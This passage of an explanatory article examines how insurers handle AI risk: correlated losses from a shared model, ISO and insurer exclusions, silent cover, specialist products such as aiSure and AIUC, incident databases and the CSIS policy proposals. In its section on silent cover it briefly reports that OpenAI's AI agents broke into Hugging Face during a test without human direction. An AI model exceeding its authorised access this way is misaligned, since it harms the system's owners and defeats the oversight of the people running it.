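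Spreading the policies evenly across three models that fail independently would reduce the loss the insurer must be able to survive, but only to about £33 million, which is still more than 17 times the figure for independent claims.

With the shared model, the insurer would also have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. It might conclude from this misleadingly good record that it was charging too much. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

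Real portfolios fall between these extremes. A model update that makes one kind of error more common would affect only some customers, and nobody has enough data to say how many.

### Who excludes what

Most American insurers build their policies from standard wording, much of it published by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes three optional forms that insurers have been able to add to business liability policies since January 2026. The table also includes individual insurers' own exclusions, which CSIS and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describe.

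| Exclusion | What it removes |
|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as libel) arising out of generative AI |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, under cover for products and completed work |
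| W. R. Berkley | Claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI |
| Some insurers of architects and engineers | Claims over AI-generated specifications, code and drawings |

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) wording is short and broad. CG 40 48, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a learning system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". A lawyer could argue that a fraud detector meets this definition because it creates a response. The phrase "arising out of" might also extend the exclusion to an advertisement that a person wrote after asking a chatbot for ideas. ISO's form for products uses the same phrase for physical harm.

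Berkley's wording goes further because an allegation that AI was involved is enough to trigger the exclusion. CSIS points out that a claimant's lawyer could deprive the defendant of cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups, including Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway, have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't mean that it has. AIG says it has no current plans to apply the one it filed. The broker Gallagher reports in *What construction companies should know* that the CG 40 47 exclusion is beginning to appear on actual policies. CSIS found that no institution has a national picture of what businesses can and can't insure. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting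 exclusions for AI agents.

### How much cover is silent

Many policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI-related losses. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and customers may find out whether a loss is covered only after making a claim.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found a public position or a policy that might apply in 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these, 52.7% were explicit cover, 27.5% were silent and 19.7% were exclusions. The explicit-cover figure is an upper limit, because they relied heavily on marketing pages instead of signed contracts.

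By contrast, Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports Trout and colleagues' finding that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from conventional policies. The two figures can both be right, because Leung and colleagues gave a small specialist product the same weight as an ordinary cyber policy that thousands of firms hold, while the 90% is a share of what insurers might have to pay.

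CSIS also reproduces a table of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of business insurance that marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This overstates how far insurers have withdrawn from covering AI risks. Most kinds of policy do not cover a patent dispute, for example, whether or not AI is involved, and a business needs only one policy that does.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows how uncertain silent cover can be. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* explains that most current cyber policies require an unauthorised human or malicious code deployed by a human attacker. An AI agent that breaks in during a test without human direction doesn't clearly meet either condition. Hugging Face had not disclosed a claim, so the public doesn't know whether its insurer would have paid.

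### Policies that cover AI failures

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. Munich Re and the AI's supplier agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and the supplier guarantees it to customers. If the AI performs worse than promised, Munich Re backs the supplier's payment to those customers.

This makes the frequency of claims easier to estimate, because the insurer can test the model before setting a price. Suppose the supplier guarantees an error rate of at most 5%, checked each year on 1,000 random cases, and the true rate is 4%. The sample's error rate will still exceed 5% by chance in about one year in 20, and the insurer can price that possibility without a claims history. But the price is sound only while the model and how it is used stay the same.

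The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout, insures AI agents for up to $50 million per customer. The policy covers failures such as false answers, leaked data and intellectual property infringement. AIUC combines insurance with audits and certification (Fortune, 2025). Customers must meet the company's own standard, AIUC-1, and outside testers check them every quarter. Quarterly tests deal better with changing models than a single test at the start.

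Armilla, which works with insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, offers up to $25 million in coverage for AI failures, including false answers and poor performance. Testudo, another specialist, covers lawsuits brought during the policy period over AI output, including claims for injury and defamation. It promises not to conduct invasive audits, which makes its policy easier to buy but gives it less evidence for setting the price. At launch, it refused to insure companies that build or modify AI models and concentrated on firms that use other companies' systems.

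By contrast, AXA XL's addition to its cyber policies covers firms that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use services such as ChatGPT. The covered firms can at least show AXA XL how they trained and tested their models, but most small businesses use someone else's model.

None of the specialist products that Leung and colleagues examined has a published claims history. When they wrote, Armilla and AIUC had been selling AI cover for less than two years. Munich Re has several years of experience but doesn't publish losses for aiSure. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the premiums for any of these products are close to the true cost.

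### Incident databases and the missing denominator

Researchers and journalists collect AI failures in public databases. CSIS cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, 55% more than in 2024. Insurers calculate a loss rate by dividing the number of claims by the number of policies in force for a year. They can't calculate a similar rate from the incident count because the data doesn't include how many firms or uses could have produced an incident.

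Without a count of how often AI is used, a rise in incidents can be mistaken for a rise in risk per use. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If use quadrupled too while incidents rose by 55%, incidents per use fell by about 61%. But spending is a poor measure of use, since prices change and one expensive agent may replace a thousand cheap queries.

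The count of incidents is unreliable too. If journalists become twice as likely to report a chatbot's mistake, the count can double even if the chatbots haven't changed. Firms settle some disputes privately and overlook some incidents, such as the break-ins that went unnoticed in Anthropic's records for months. Many recorded incidents also caused no loss that a policy would cover.

Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that matched the threats they list to a database of 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven insurance offers explicitly covered model drift, in which an AI gradually gets worse as the world changes, but the database had no incidents of it. Only three offers covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers may be covering the wrong risk, or drift may be common but not newsworthy, and the database doesn't show which.

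Insurers are better placed to calculate a rate because they know how many policies they have sold. If they pooled data on claims and on how many AI transactions each customer makes, they could estimate losses per policy and per transaction. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared incident database and partnerships with AI providers to track customers' use. Customers might reasonably object to their AI provider sharing that information with their insurer.

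### The CSIS proposals and the case for exclusions

CSIS published its proposals in September 2026. It fears that firms will avoid AI they can't insure, and recommends four measures:

- NIST should run a database of AI incidents, with voluntary anonymous reports for routine failures and compulsory ones for severe failures in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
- State and federal officials should agree on how broad exclusions may be, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI.
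- Congress should prepare a layered backstop, in which private insurers or developers pay first, the industry pays next and the government covers the most extreme losses.
- Governments should license independent organisations to check AI systems against measurable standards.

CSIS expects the proposed database to let actuaries estimate basic loss rates. The database is modeled on the American aviation reporting system, which receives tens of thousands of reports a year from pilots and controllers. But voluntary reports are not a random sample, and aviation accident rates are calculated by dividing the number of accidents by the number of flights or flight hours, which are recorded separately. To produce loss rates, the database would need a similar measure of how much AI is used.

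Making insurers state whether they cover AI risks looks like the easiest of the four to justify. Lloyd's began requiring the same for cyber risks in 2019. Some customers would lose cover they thought they had, but they would find out before they needed to claim.

CSIS also argues that a backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay, but the government would still be taking on risk. If it covered everything above £10 million in the shared-model example, it would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100, yet bear 90% of the expected loss. Such cheap protection could also encourage firms to rely even more on one model, which is why CSIS wants private money at risk first.

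The proposal for licensed checkers most directly addresses what insurers can't see. It builds on an idea from Fathom, a nonprofit that also paid for the CSIS research. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that governments would license the checkers and that state bills would bar their staff from owning shares in the firms they check. These rules would reduce the conflict of interest, but a checker that depends on repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient.

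Others see the exclusions as sensible, or at least not alarming. In *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, calls the ISO forms an important step in helping insurers define, price and manage AI risk. An insurer that promises £100 million of cover on £1 million of premiums may fail when its customers need it, which would also hurt customers who never used AI. Even Trout and colleagues, who want the market to grow, recommend excluding losses from failures at the companies that supply AI models, because such failures could lead to more claims at once than insurers can yet absorb.

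Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that insurance policies already cover this liability when they don't mention AI, and that specialist cover will grow like cyber insurance, a $16.6 billion business in the United States. CSIS responds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. It also cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed mainly on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security.

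Unknown exposure is a stronger reason to exclude a model failure that could hit thousands of customers at once than to exclude one firm's libellous advertisement. For the advertisement, the insurer could cap its loss at a modest sum and learn from the claims. Intelligent Insurer's *Insurers risk ‘silent AI’ without exposure visibility* (2026) reports a similar view from Raphael Troitzsch of Boston Consulting Group, who suggests starting with specific risks and defined limits. Berkley's exclusion does not distinguish between the two cases. But a narrow exclusion can be hard to apply, because when a model is opaque, nobody may be able to tell whether a false statement came from a general defect or from one customer's instructions.

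### What a premium leaves out

A premium is based on what the insurer expects to pay, which can be far less than the harm. Suppose a recruitment tool unfairly rejects 1,000 applicants, who lose £5,000 each, or £5 million in total. If only ten of them discover what happened and win £20,000 each, the insurer pays £200,000, or 4% of the harm, plus legal costs.

Policy limits also reduce how much of a loss insurers cover. If an AI agent caused $10 billion of damage and its owner had $50 million of cover, the insurer would pay 0.5% of the total. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while it faces multibillion-dollar claims. OpenAI's standard terms also limit what a business customer can recover to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, except for some intellectual property claims. A customer that paid $20,000 in that period could therefore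 recover no more than $20,000 for most losses.

A premium can also change while the amount of harm stays the same. A court ruling that made it easier for rejected applicants to sue would raise the price of insuring the same tool. A bill in Ohio would make it harder to sue over an AI system that a licensed organisation had checked. The premium for a checked system might then fall because the system was safer, or because the people it harmed were less likely to win in court.

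Strict liability, which makes businesses pay for all the harm they cause even if they were not careless, would bring premiums closer to the full cost of that harm. But Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that it could leave potential victims worse off if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety was worth.

Premiums are more informative when compared. If an insurer offers two similar firms the same cover but charges one half as much because its AI passed a demanding test, the lower price is evidence that the insurer expects fewer or smaller claims from that firm. This evidence is better than a risk register rating in one respect, because the insurer loses money if it is wrong.
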